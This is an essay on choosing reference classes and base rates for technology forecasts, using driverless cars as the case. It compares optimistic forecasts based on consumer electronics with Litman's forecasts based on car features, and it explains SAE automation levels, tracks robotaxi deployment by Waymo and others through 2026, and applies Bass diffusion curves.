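# Choosing reference classes for AI forecasts: lessons from driverless cars

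## What a reference class is and how driving automation is described

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar to the case in question and whose outcomes the forecaster uses to make a starting estimate. AI forecasters use reference classes because nothing quite like AI has happened before, but they disagree about which ones to use. Driverless cars are a good test of this practice because people have publicly forecast their progress for well over a decade by comparing them with phones, gearboxes, aircraft and robot races. Enough has happened since to judge whether many of those comparisons were right.

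By 2014, Google's test cars had driven hundreds of thousands of miles on specially mapped routes, in fair weather, with a human ready to intervene. Nobody could buy one. A forecast of when such cars would do most of the driving depends on what the forecaster compares them to. *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* (Litman, 2026) describes optimists who compare them to smartphones, digital cameras and personal computers, which quickly replaced what came before them. These optimists expect driverless cars to displace most human driving by 2030. Todd Litman, who founded the Victoria Transport Policy Institute, a transport research group, instead reasoned from new car parts like the automatic transmission, which took nearly five decades to saturate its market. *Ready or waiting?* (Litman, 2014) assumed a first sale around 2020 and put driverless cars at about 40% of travel in the 2040s,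 with most vehicles able to drive themselves only in the 2050s.

The two answers are more than twenty years apart, even though the two forecasters could agree on every fact about the sensors and software and on the year of the first sale. They differ because they use different base rates. A base rate is how often, or how fast, the outcome occurred within the reference class. Litman's base rate for new vehicle technologies was two to five decades from first sale to saturation, which is far longer than the base rate for phones.

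### The inside view and the outside view

The idea of forecasting from a class of similar cases comes mainly from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), they distinguished information about the case being predicted from information about similar cases. Someone predicting the sales of a new novel, for example, knows its author, style and plot, and may also know how novels in general sell. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely mainly on the first kind of information, even when it is scanty and unreliable.

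This habit is worst in planning. Scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take despite long experience of missing their own deadlines, and engineers also underestimate repair times for power stations. Kahneman and Tversky named this the planning fallacy. Part of their explanation is that a planner walks through the steps, sees that each possible mishap is unlikely, and concludes that the plan will hold. But if ten independent things each have a 10% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one of them does is about 65%. They proposed asking how long such projects usually take instead of listing mishaps.

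Forecasting from the details, plans and mechanisms of the case itself is called the inside view, and forecasting from the outcomes of similar past cases is called the outside view. People have since stretched the second term to cover so much that some would rather drop it, according to EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view*. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) blames overly optimistic forecasts on the inside view and gives an example. In 1976 Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum on decision making. Everyone wrote down an estimate of the time to a complete draft, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up, and that the rest had all taken between seven and ten years. The expert had already known this when the team made its estimates,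 but it had not affected anyone's answer. The team carried on and finished about eight years later.

The story is memorable, but it is weak evidence. Kahneman later conceded in McKinsey Quarterly that the accuracy of the outside view in that one case "was surely a fluke". His general argument, he wrote, is that the outside view gives roughly the right answer if the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly. Choosing one is easy for school curricula but much harder for a machine that nobody has built before.

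Nobody has to pick one view and discard the other. Kahneman and Tversky gave a rule for combining them:

estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

ρ is the correlation between the forecaster's past predictions and what actually happened. It ranges from 0 for someone whose impressions are worthless to 1 for someone who is never wrong. In their example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind average 4,000. The editor thinks they would pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Doubling 0.8 and subtracting 1 gives 0.6 as a rough estimate of ρ, so the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

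The same rule shows why the choice of class matters so much for a new technology. Suppose an engineer in 2014 expects driverless cars to take over by 2020, while one reference class averages 2030 and another 2055 (the figures are only for illustration). If ρ is 0.8 for engineers' forecasts of this kind, the corrected dates are 2022 and 2027, only five years apart. If ρ is 0.2, they are 2028 and 2048, which are 20 years apart. The less anyone can foresee from the details, the more the corrected date depends on the class. Detailed knowledge also adds little precision. Under standard statistical assumptions, the width of the uncertainty range for a single case is the width for the class times √(1 − ρ²), so a ρ of 0.4 narrows it by only 8%.

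Kahneman and Tversky offered all this as suggestions for better practice and said that no one had systematically evaluated the procedure. Its best-known practical use was in transport. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, turned the outside view into a working method for large construction projects, with a proposed Edinburgh tram line as the first case. The American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005. Flyvbjerg blames bad project forecasts on honest optimism and strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately skew the numbers. Basing forecasts on the actual outcomes of comparable projects avoids both problems.

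Most optimistic predictions about driverless cars, according to Litman, come from people with a financial interest in the industry. Flyvbjerg's method guards against such optimism only when promoters have little say over the reference class. There is little room for argument about grouping a tram line with other rail projects, but a promoter of driverless cars can choose smartphones as the reference class.

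### One case, many classes

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. One can classify the same event in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification (Hájek 2007, *The reference class problem is your problem too*). Hájek argues that the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations of probability each face a version of the problem, which many had treated as a defect only of frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency within some class. So a forecaster cannot avoid the problem by saying that their probabilities are just degrees of belief. The rules of probability govern how those degrees of belief must fit together, but they do not determine which class to use.

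Kahneman and Tversky recognized that using the class most similar to the case has drawbacks. For a new novel, a forecaster could use the same author's earlier books, books on the same topic, or hard-cover novels in general. The broad class has plenty of data but includes very different books. The author's own books are the closest match, but there are few of them, and the new one may fall outside the range of the earlier ones. The trade-off is harsher for driverless cars because the closest class contains only the driverless car, which had no outcomes in 2014.

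*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that purely statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem when someone makes predictions about many individuals at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. The arrival of driverless cars is an individual case, so more data of the usual kind will not settle which reference class to use.

Kahneman and Tversky were, if anything, more pessimistic about this kind of question than their followers have been. They listed predicting the date of an effective cure for leukemia among "essentially unique" problems, for which the expert has little or no data from a reference class. They also said it is hard to find a reference class for the time a novel product takes to reach the market. Forecasting driverless cars in 2014 looks much more like these problems than like forecasting a tram line. For such cases, Kahneman and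 Tversky suggested comparing a different quantity. Absolute costs have little in common across development projects in different technologies, but one can compare how far each project ran over budget. For driverless cars, the equivalent would be to estimate how late announced launches tend to be instead of predicting the launch date directly.

In practice, people defend a reference class by comparing its features with those of the case at hand. Litman argues against using smartphones as a class for driverless cars because cars last longer, cost more, face heavier regulation, and can kill when they fail, rather than just cause a nuisance. These reasons are sensible, but they are facts about the particular case, so choosing a class for the outside view unavoidably relies on the inside view. A forecaster can therefore settle on an answer first and then find a class that supports it. One attempt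 to prevent this is structured analogies, a procedure that fixes the rule for turning cases into a forecast beforehand.

### Capability and deployment

Some of the disagreement over reference classes goes away once forecasters specify what they are forecasting. A capability forecast gives a date by which a system will be able to do a task to a stated standard, such as driving across a city with nobody at the wheel and crashing no more often than a human driver. A deployment forecast covers when, where and how widely the system will be in use, such as in half of new cars sold.

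Litman's 2014 article assumes, "for argument's sake", that driverless cars will go on sale in 2020, though it allows that technical problems might delay this to the 2030s or 2040s. Its later dates, for how the cars spread, follow from that assumption and the record of earlier car parts. The automatic transmission is decent evidence about how an expensive optional feature spreads once dealers stock it, but no evidence about when engineers will get a car to cope with roadworks in the rain. Scoring the article as a single forecast therefore mixes a guess about engineering with a base rate about car buyers.

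The standard a forecast sets for driverless cars matters as much as its date. A car that completes one trip on a good day has shown some ability, but a commercial service needs cars that complete nearly every trip, and forecasts often don't specify which standard they mean.

### The levels of driving automation

Many forecasts define the standard a car must meet as a level of driving automation. The usual scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which first issued it in January 2014. The table is based on SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), and its last column gives the nearest equivalent on an older US government scale.

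| SAE level | What the system does | What the human does | Where it works | 2013 US level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns, or steps in for a moment | Drives | Not applicable | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, not both | Does the rest and watches the road | Set conditions | 1 |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and steps in | Set conditions | 2 |
| 3 | Does all the driving | Need not watch, but must take over on request | Set conditions | 3 |
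| 4 | Does all the driving and copes with its own failures | Rides, or is not there | Set conditions | 4 |
| 5 | The same as level 4 | The same as level 4 | Wherever a human driver could manage | 4 |

Most people use "driver assistance" to mean levels 1 and 2, though SAE reserves the term for level 1. The main division is between levels 2 and 3. At level 2, the human is still the driver, however little they do. At level 3, they can look away but must be ready to take over. A car can be driverless only at level 4 or above, meaning that it operates on public roads with no human in it who is responsible for driving.

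The "set conditions" are the operating domain (SAE calls it the "operational design domain"), meaning the places, roads, speeds and weather in which the maker designed the system to drive itself. A level doesn't indicate how large that domain is. One of SAE's examples of level 4 is a vehicle that carries passengers along a specific route inside a corporate campus, but a taxi that drives itself across a whole city at any hour is also level 4. A forecast of "level 4 by 2020" that doesn't specify the domain is therefore very easy to fulfil, and we learn little if it comes true.

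The levels also describe individual features, so one car can have a level 2 feature for the motorway and a level 4 feature for parking itself. The manufacturer assigns the level by what it designed the feature to do, not by how well the feature does it. SAE International's *Automated Driving* pointed out in 2014 that the levels imply no particular order of arrival on the market. The definitions therefore gave a forecaster who saw level 2 cars on sale no grounds to expect levels 3, 4 and 5 to follow in turn.

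Driverless cars can still get help from people elsewhere. SAE defines remote assistance as a human at a distance giving the car information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage. For example, if a car stops for a large object in its lane, a human might see through its cameras that the object is an empty bag and tell the car to continue. The car still does all the driving. If the human steers or brakes in real time, SAE calls this remote driving and does not count it as automation. This distinction matters for judging forecasts because a car still counts as driverless if it receives remote assistance, but not if someone is driving it remotely.

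### What "level 4" meant in old forecasts

Anyone reading forecasts from the mid-2010s has to check which scale the writer used. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, published its own scale in 2013, with level 4 as the highest. In NHTSA's *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*, a level 4 vehicle performs all safety-critical driving functions "for an entire trip", with or without anyone on board, and the driver need not be available at any point. At the time, NHTSA gave the Google car as an example of level 3 and knew of no prototype that could use public roads without a driver in the seat, ready to take control.

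The 2013 definition of level 4 does not mention an operating domain. Brad Templeton, a writer on robot cars, explains in *A Critique of NHTSA and SAE "Levels" of self-driving* that SAE split the old top level in two, keeping 4 for cars that drive themselves on some roads and adding 5 for cars that can handle everything a human can. The old level 4 strictly covers both, but many forecasters used it to mean roughly what SAE calls level 5. For example, Litman wrote in 2014 of "unrestricted level 4 operation" and of vehicles that must anticipate all possible conditions. The 2026 edition of Litman's forecasts calls the same thing level 5.

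The two scales also have a smaller mismatch at the lowest levels. The regulator counted electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking as level 1, while SAE leaves them at level 0 because they act only for a moment. An old figure for the share of cars with "level 1 automation" may therefore consist mostly of cars that have only these features.

Both scales were in use until 2016, when the US Department of Transportation told manufacturers to use SAE's definitions. Before then, according to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*, some in the industry and the press had taken the 2013 scale for a competing or even a joint standard. This confusion can change whether a forecast counts as correct. A robotaxi, a driverless car that passengers can hail, is SAE level 4 if it keeps to one mapped city. Waymo, which grew out of Google's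 car project, opened such a service to the general public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. By that measure, a 2014 promise of "level 4 by 2020" came true roughly on time, and a 2014 doubt that "level 4" would arrive before the 2030s looks clearly wrong. If both writers meant a car that could go anywhere, the promise failed and the doubt may still prove right.

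## What exactly was forecast, and what has happened by December 2026

Forecasts that driverless cars would "arrive" by some date referred to at least six events, from a car finishing a test course with nobody inside to driverless cars making up much of the traffic. The first four happened over 18 years, and the last two had still not happened by December 2026.

| Event | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
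| A staged demonstration | November 2007 | Cars with nobody aboard finished a race among other traffic on a closed air base, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency |
| A public ride with nobody at the wheel | October 2015 | Google sent a blind man, Steve Mahan, through Austin alone in a car with no steering wheel |
| A paid service in one city | October 2020 | Waymo opened its service near Phoenix to the general public |
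| Service in ten US cities | February 2026 | Waymo began carrying invited riders in four more cities, which made ten |
| A privately owned car that drives anywhere | Not yet | Nobody sells one |
| A large share of new sales or of miles | Not yet | Waymo drove about 0.04% of California's miles in the third quarter of 2026 |

The 2015 date is generous because Google arranged that trip. A stricter judge could count it as another demonstration and use late 2019 instead, when Waymo began carrying some of its regular test passengers near Phoenix without a driver.

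Litman's 2014 article was about the last two events, and the optimists who expect human driving to have mostly disappeared by 2030 are forecasting the last one. Driverless taxis in ten cities don't settle either forecast, although people often cite them as if they did. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has graded his own dated predictions every year since 2018, gives one reason for the confusion in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). He recalls that "self driving car" used to suggest a family car that took its owner anywhere. The term now suggests a driverless taxi service.

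### From one suburb to fifteen cities

Waymo took three years to go from testing cars with no driver to offering them to the public. It began testing with nobody at the wheel in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, in November 2017. It launched a paid service in the area in December 2018, but kept an employee behind the wheel. It opened driverless rides to the public there in October 2020.

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, was the early leader in San Francisco. It was the first company with a regular service in the downtown of a major city, according to Brooks, and it soon expanded to others. In August 2023 California's regulator allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise hit her too, stopped, and then pulled over to the kerb with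 her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere, and GM gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Cruise's software was no worse in November 2023 than in September, but after an accident in October, the number of its cars carrying passengers fell from hundreds to zero. The accident mattered for forecasts of deployment, though not for forecasts of capability, because deployment also depended on regulators, public trust and how long an owner would keep paying.

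Waymo kept expanding. It opened to everyone in San Francisco in 2024, then added Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and reached Miami in January 2026, according to EVMagz. On 24 February 2026 it started in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, which brought it to ten metropolitan areas, according to Associated Press' *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026). Waymo took five years and four months to get from its first city to its tenth, but less than seven months to add the next five: Nashville by July, Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, and Las Vegas on 14 September.

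The tenth US city opened in February 2026 if a service for invited riders counts. If the service must be open to everyone, the tenth opened six to eight months later, between 20 August and 14 October. In *Ready to Ride* (2026), Waymo said it would choose its first passengers in the four new cities from a waiting list and open to everyone later in the year. According to Waymo, it opened Dallas to anyone with the app on 4 August and Houston on 20 August. Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa followed on 14 October. Houston was at best the tenth such city, even if Miami, Nashville and Orlando were all open to everyone by the summer. Even if none of them was, the October openings brought the total to ten. Waymo was not careful about this distinction in a July post, which already referred to more than ten cities where anyone could download the app and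 hail a car.

Counts of the cities also differ. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 at the start of September, and Las Vegas brought that total to 15. Mario Herger, who writes a blog about driverless cars, counted 16 in *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (2026) because he lists San José separately from San Francisco. Neither total includes Detroit, where Waymo began testing cars downtown with no driver in October 2026 (Kast and Grainer, 2026, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*).

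Counting cities also gives a city with a few dozen cars the same weight as one with a thousand. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, relays a Bloomberg breakdown that adds up to at least 3,800 Waymo cars at the start of September. More than 1,200 were in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, so these three areas had about two-thirds of the fleet. San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa had dozens each. The Las Vegas service covered 24 square miles in October, according to Waymo, while the one in the San Francisco area covered more than 330.

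### Tesla, the smaller US services and China

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars. These were arguably not driverless, because a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat of each car was responsible for stopping it if necessary. Tesla later removed the employees from some cars. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla's cars had driven 380,000 miles without an employee on board by late July 2026 and more than a million by 3 September.

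In October Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, said that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest". He was responding to a chart that showed Tesla driving 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in a week, against 406,000 for Waymo. Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that the chart compared Tesla's best week ever with Waymo's weekly average for April to June. Nationwide, Tesla's best week was 558,000 miles, while Waymo averaged 3.9 million a week in the spring.

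On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari wrote in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included miles with a monitor on board. If Tesla had matched its record October week in every week since early September, it would have reached only about 8 million driverless miles. Either the fleet's weekly mileage rose a lot in the autumn or the total includes supervised driving. By the time of the announcement, Tesla had more than 1,300 robotaxis, including some two-seat Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals.

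Zoox, which Amazon owns, was running a small free service in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco at the start of 2026. Motional began giving Uber customers driverless rides in Las Vegas around the start of December, according to Focal News' *Uber, Motional Launch Fully Driverless Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (2026).

China has services on a similar scale. The search company Baidu began charging for rides with no staff on board in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, and reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Its smaller rivals Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis in Chinese cities and have expanded to the Gulf. Baidu said in early 2025 that it had taken safety staff out of its cars throughout mainland China, where it operated in more than ten cities. A forecast of "ten cities" that didn't name a country may have come true about a year before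 the same forecast for American cities.

### How much driving this is

The best public figures come from California, where robotaxi companies must report to the state's Public Utilities Commission. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) calculates from these reports that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September 2026, its busiest month in the state and 50% above September 2025. Its cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter.

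According to the Federal Highway Administration, vehicles in California cover a little over 300 billion miles a year, or nearly 80 billion a quarter. Waymo's share was about 0.04%, roughly one mile in 2,400. Its cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of those miles, so Waymo miles with a rider made up about one in 4,500 of all miles driven in the state. Waymo is strongest in California. Lambert puts its national total for the second quarter at 50.7 million miles, about 0.006% of all US driving.

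Rides and miles can move in opposite directions. Between the second and third quarters, Waymo's California mileage rose by 18% while its rides fell by 3%. Hubbard offers several possible reasons for the extra empty driving: a fleet that had grown faster than demand, cars moving into new areas before they opened, and the after-effects of a pause in freeway driving that lasted more than two months. It isn't possible to tell from the commission's data which of these matters most.

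Any extrapolation depends heavily on which measure is used. Waymo's California mileage nearly doubled in a year. If it kept doubling every year, it would reach a tenth of the state's driving in about eight years. If it instead grew 50% a year, the growth rate of September's rides, it would take 13 or 14 years. Neither figure is a forecast, since no product keeps up one growth rate for that long.

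The national number of rides is less certain. In February Waymo said it was on track for more than a million a week by the end of 2026. Herger estimated about 4 million a month in September, which would be close to that. He scaled up a figure of 1.4 million a month for the San Francisco area. The San Francisco figure looks too high for the summer, because Waymo averaged only about 1.25 million rides a month in all of California in July and August. California had about 55% of the fleet. If cars elsewhere were as busy in September as those in California, the national total would have been around 650,000 a week.

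### Whether a car that calls for help is driverless

All of these services rely on people who can advise a car remotely, so Brooks thinks they don't count as driverless. In his view, the companies promised cars that needed no human input but delivered cars that only appear to need none. When Cruise disclosed that people had been helping its cars a few percent of the time, he wrote "THIS IS NOT DRIVERLESS" in his scorecard and assumed the same of Waymo unless it clearly said otherwise.

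Those who disagree reply that occasional advice doesn't make the adviser a driver. Waymo said in 2024 that its software stays in control of the car at all times and can disregard suggestions from its remote staff. SAE's definitions support this reply, so Brooks's claim that calling for help is "not what level 4 promises" is weak. His argument is stronger on what the public expected and on money. A driverless taxi is supposed to be cheap because nobody is paid to drive it, and paying remote helpers reduces that saving.

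Brooks wrote in January 2026 that people believed the cars needed help "every few miles". The California figures give a much lower rate. Waymo's remote staff dealt with 161,824 stops in the third quarter, about 4 for every 100 rides, or one every 200 miles or so. Many of these stops must have involved empty cars. If they were spread evenly over all the miles, a passenger on a ride of average length (4.25 miles) would have met one about 2% of the time. The count may leave out help that a car received without stopping, so it doesn't prove Brooks's figure wrong, but it makes it hard to believe that a person is quietly running each car.

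The load is also light on an average day. The stops came to about 1,760 a day across the state, or 73 an hour. The commission's figures don't include durations, but if, for illustration, each stop took three minutes and the requests arrived evenly, four people on duty around the clock could have handled them all.

Driverless cars' requests for human help do not always arrive evenly. On 20 December 2025 a power cut spread across San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as the law requires, but they "may occasionally request a confirmation check" from a human first, according to a company statement issued three days later and quoted by Brooks. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent a burst of requests that the remote staff could not answer quickly. Cars waited at junctions, blocking some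 of them, and Waymo suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

Brooks takes this as proof that the cars depend on people. Waymo described the checks as a precaution left over from its early days and said it was updating the cars to act more decisively in a power cut. Both accounts can be true, because the cars could mostly do the task but Waymo had still built a system that seized up when too many of them requested confirmation at once. An average rate of assistance doesn't show that weakness, which appears only when many cars meet the same problem together. SAE also expects a level 4 car to handle its own failures, which a car does poorly if it stops in a junction.

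Brooks mentions that Waymo also pays people around $20, through an app, to go and fix small problems, such as a door that a passenger has left open. These people aren't drivers, but anyone forecasting how many jobs robotaxis will remove, or when they will turn a profit, has to count them as well as the remote staff.

The answer to this dispute can determine whether a forecast scores well or badly. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By the start of 2025 he conceded that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like one, eight years early. He still didn't mark the prediction as wrong, because humans were in the loop and Waymo's cars were less flexible than human drivers about where they stopped. Suppose another forecaster had given Brooks's prediction a 90% probability. The Brier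 score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. This forecaster would get a terrible 0.81 if Waymo's service counts, but a nearly perfect 0.01 if it doesn't and nothing better appears before 2032.

For most purposes it makes sense to count Waymo's cars as driverless, because nobody in the car is responsible for driving and help is infrequent. A forecaster can still legitimately use Brooks's stricter meaning, as long as they say so beforehand.

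### Write the terms first

The first rule of practice is therefore to write down what would make the forecast true or false (its resolution terms) before looking for analogies. "Driverless taxis in ten cities by the end of 2026" sounds precise, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano has made bets on a ten-city threshold, but the record above shows how much it leaves open. A usable version might read like this:

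> By 31 December 2026, at least ten US metropolitan areas will each have a service that lets any adult hail a paid ride by app, without an invitation, in a car with no employee on board. Staff may remotely assist the car but not drive it. Each service must cover at least 50 square miles and must have run for 90 days. Neighbouring cities in one metropolitan area count as one.

Each of these conditions could change the result. Waymo had ten cities in February if invited riders count, but it may have needed until October to open ten of them to everyone. In that case, the 90-day condition alone would push the date into January 2027 and make the forecast false. If the minimum area had been 100 square miles instead of 50, only six of the 14 cities in Bloomberg's breakdown would have qualified at the start of September. People don't have to agree that these conditions are the right ones, but the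 conditions do have to be written down before anyone knows which of them will decide the outcome.

A forecaster has to define the event before choosing an analogy, because each of the six events has its own comparable cases. Earlier engineering prizes can help in forecasting a demonstration, and the expansion of other licensed local services can help in forecasting the spread from one city to ten. Neither helps much in forecasting how fast households will replace their cars. A forecaster who starts with an appealing analogy also tends to adopt its unit of measurement. Someone who compares driverless cars to smartphones, for example, may count buyers, but a robotaxi passenger buys no car. Driverless rides could grow for years while households bought no driverless cars, and a forecast based on the smartphone sales curve would miss that growth.

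## Forecasting from the sales histories of earlier products

Most people who forecast how fast driverless cars would spread looked at how fast customers had bought earlier products. Optimists tended to look at consumer electronics, while Litman looked at car parts and features. Both expected adoption to follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then quick, then slow again as the market filled up. They disagreed about whether this would take one decade or five.

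### The analogies that forecasters actually stated

Litman cites reports by the think tank RethinkX, the investment firm ARK and the consultancy McKinsey as examples of optimistic forecasts that reasoned from consumer electronics, but the reports only partly fit that description.

The RethinkX report *Rethinking Transportation 2020-2030* (Arbib and Seba, 2017) is the closest example of this method. Arbib and Seba predicted that fleets of driverless electric taxis would provide 95% of US passenger miles within ten years of widespread regulatory approval, which they expected in 2021. They wrote that the shift would follow an S-curve, as it had for digital cameras, mobile phones and microwave ovens. But most of their argument was about cost. They estimated that a driverless taxi would cost 16 cents a mile in 2021, compared with 65 cents for a new petrol car and 34 cents to run a car that was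 already paid off. They knew of no market in which a tenfold cost advantage had failed to displace the older product.

ARK's case also relied on cost. In *Mobility-As-A-Service*, Keeney (2017) expected driverless taxis to be commercially available in 2019 at 35 cents a mile, about half the full cost of driving one's own car, and to be the dominant form of door-to-door travel by the late 2020s.

McKinsey's *Automotive revolution* (2016) doesn't really belong in this group. It said that up to 15% of new cars sold in 2030 could be fully autonomous, but only once the technical and regulatory problems were resolved. An article with a similar outlook in the trade magazine AI Online draws its lesson from driver assistance, a car feature, and lists price among the things that had slowed its spread.

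Deloitte's *The future of mobility* is the clearest example of forecasting from the electronics class. In its model, if people adopted shared and autonomous vehicles as quickly as they had adopted smartphones, mobile phones and the internet, significant change would begin within five years, but personal transport would take 25 years to change dramatically.

Litman sets out the rival class in a table, abridged here:

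| Technology | Time from first sale to saturation | Typical extra cost | Share of the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission | 50 years (1940s–90s) | $1,500 | 90% in the US, 50% worldwide |
| Air bags | 25 years (1973–98) | A few hundred dollars | 100%, because US law requires them |
| Hybrid cars | Over 25 years | $5,000 | Uncertain, about 4% so far |
| Navigation systems | Over 30 years | $500 and falling | Probably over 80% |
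| Subscription services such as OnStar | 15 years | $400 a year | 5–10% |
| Electric cars | Over 100 years | $10,000 for high performance | Probably over 80% |

This class has a clear advantage over the electronics class because it includes products that most buyers turned down. The digital cameras, smartphones and microwave ovens in that other class all succeeded. Anyone who forecasts only from successful products is assuming that the new product will take over and estimating only when it will happen.

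Litman's reference class has problems too. The figure for electric cars depends on counting from the late 1800s. Libby's *From Prediction to Reality*, RethinkX's review of its own forecast, points out that diesel cars still outsold electric ones in Norway in 2017, but battery-electric cars made up about 94% of new sales there in 2025. Norway isn't a typical market, because it taxed electric cars very lightly, but it shows that a new kind of car can come to dominate new sales in under a decade with enough government support.

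Both sides use navigation as an example. Litman says it took more than 30 years to spread. Arbib and Seba cite Google Maps' driving directions as a product that beat its rivals on the day it appeared. Both are right, because factory-fitted systems spread slowly while drivers got the same function from phones they already owned. A forecast of satellite navigation that counted only factory-fitted systems would have missed most of its users.

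Arbib and Seba make a similar objection to the whole car-feature class. They complain that mainstream analysts treat self-driving as a feature "like rustproofing or alloy wheels", which buyers add to a car they were going to own anyway. If people buy rides instead of cars, the sales histories of car options are the wrong basis for a forecast.

### The Bass model

To get from a sales history to a dated forecast, most researchers fit a curve. The usual one comes from Frank Bass, a marketing scholar who published it in 1969. Let F(t) be the share of all eventual buyers who have bought the product t years after launch. The model assumes that people who haven't yet bought do so at a yearly rate of

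p + q × F(t)

Here p, the coefficient of innovation, is the rate at which people buy whatever anyone else does. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures the pull of those who already own the product, so its effect grows as F grows. Starting from no buyers at launch, this rule produces the curve

F(t) = (1 − e^−(p+q)t) / (1 + (q/p) e^−(p+q)t)

The time to half adoption is a handy summary of a class. Set F(t) to ½ and write x for e^−(p+q)t. Then 2(1 − x) = 1 + (q/p)x, which makes x equal to 1/(2 + q/p). Taking logarithms,

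time to half adoption = ln(2 + q/p) / (p + q)

Marketing researchers often quote averages of about p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 for past products. With those values q/p is 12.7, and half the buyers have bought after ln(14.7)/0.41, or about 6.6 years. For a slow class, take p = 0.002 and q = 0.15, which are made-up values for illustration. Half adoption then takes ln(77)/0.152, or about 29 years. The whole curves look like this:

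| Years after launch | Fast class | Slow class |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 81% | 4.5% |
| 20 | Over 99% | 21% |
| 30 | Over 99% | 55% |

The slow curve takes 43 years to reach 90%, close to the 50 years Litman gives for the automatic transmission. The two curves are easy to tell apart within five years of launch, so a forecaster with a few years of sales figures doesn't need an analogy to choose between them. Analogies matter most before launch, when there are no sales data to fit a curve to.

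### Choosing p and q for a product nobody has sold

Lavasani, Jin and Du (2016), in *Market Penetration Model for Autonomous Vehicles*, based a forecast of this kind on earlier technologies. The first author's dissertation, Sadat Lavasani Bozorg (2016), *Potential Implication of Automated Vehicle Technologies on Travel Behavior and System Modeling*, fits Bass curves to US data on four products and then chooses parameter values for driverless cars. The last column below gives the results of applying the half-adoption formula to those values.

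| Product | p | q | Years to half adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars, from 1920 | 0.0002 | 0.091 | 65 |
| Hybrid cars (the Toyota Prius) | 0.010 | 0.390 | 9 |
| Internet | 0.007 | 0.391 | 10 |
| Mobile phones | 0.002 | 0.264 | 19 |
| Driverless cars (assumed) | 0.001 | 0.342 | 17 |

Sadat Lavasani Bozorg chose the value of p for driverless cars by judgment, reasoning that buyers would be more cautious than they had been about hybrids or the internet, but less cautious than about the first cars. The value of q comes from a second fit to Prius sales that also accounts for the car's price and national income. The market size comes from the fitted curve for the internet, which levelled off at about 76% of Americans. Rounding this to 75% of households, with one car each, gives 87 million driverless cars. Assuming sales start in 2025, the model predicts that 1.3 million will be sold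 by 2030 and 36 million by 2040, and that the market will be full in 2059.

Surprisingly, the table shows hybrids, a car technology, as twice as fast as mobile phones. A Bass curve measures progress towards the product's own sales ceiling, and the Prius got halfway quickly because its fitted ceiling was only about 1.7 million cars. The dissertation applies that pace to a ceiling 50 times higher, and nothing in the sales of the Prius supports that step. The curves explain over 99% of the variation in past sales, but a good fit to hybrids is no evidence that driverless cars will behave like hybrids.

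The result also depends heavily on which product each parameter comes from. Taking both p and q from the second hybrid fit would cut the time to half adoption from 17 years to 9. Keeping p at 0.001 but taking q from conventional cars would raise it to 49 years. All three choices are defensible, and their results span almost the whole range between the optimists' forecasts and Litman's.

In this model, raising the initial extra cost of a driverless car from $10,000 to $30,000 delays adoption by only about one year. Such a small effect is hard to believe for a purchase this large, and the dissertation acknowledges that the Bass model handles outside influences such as price poorly.

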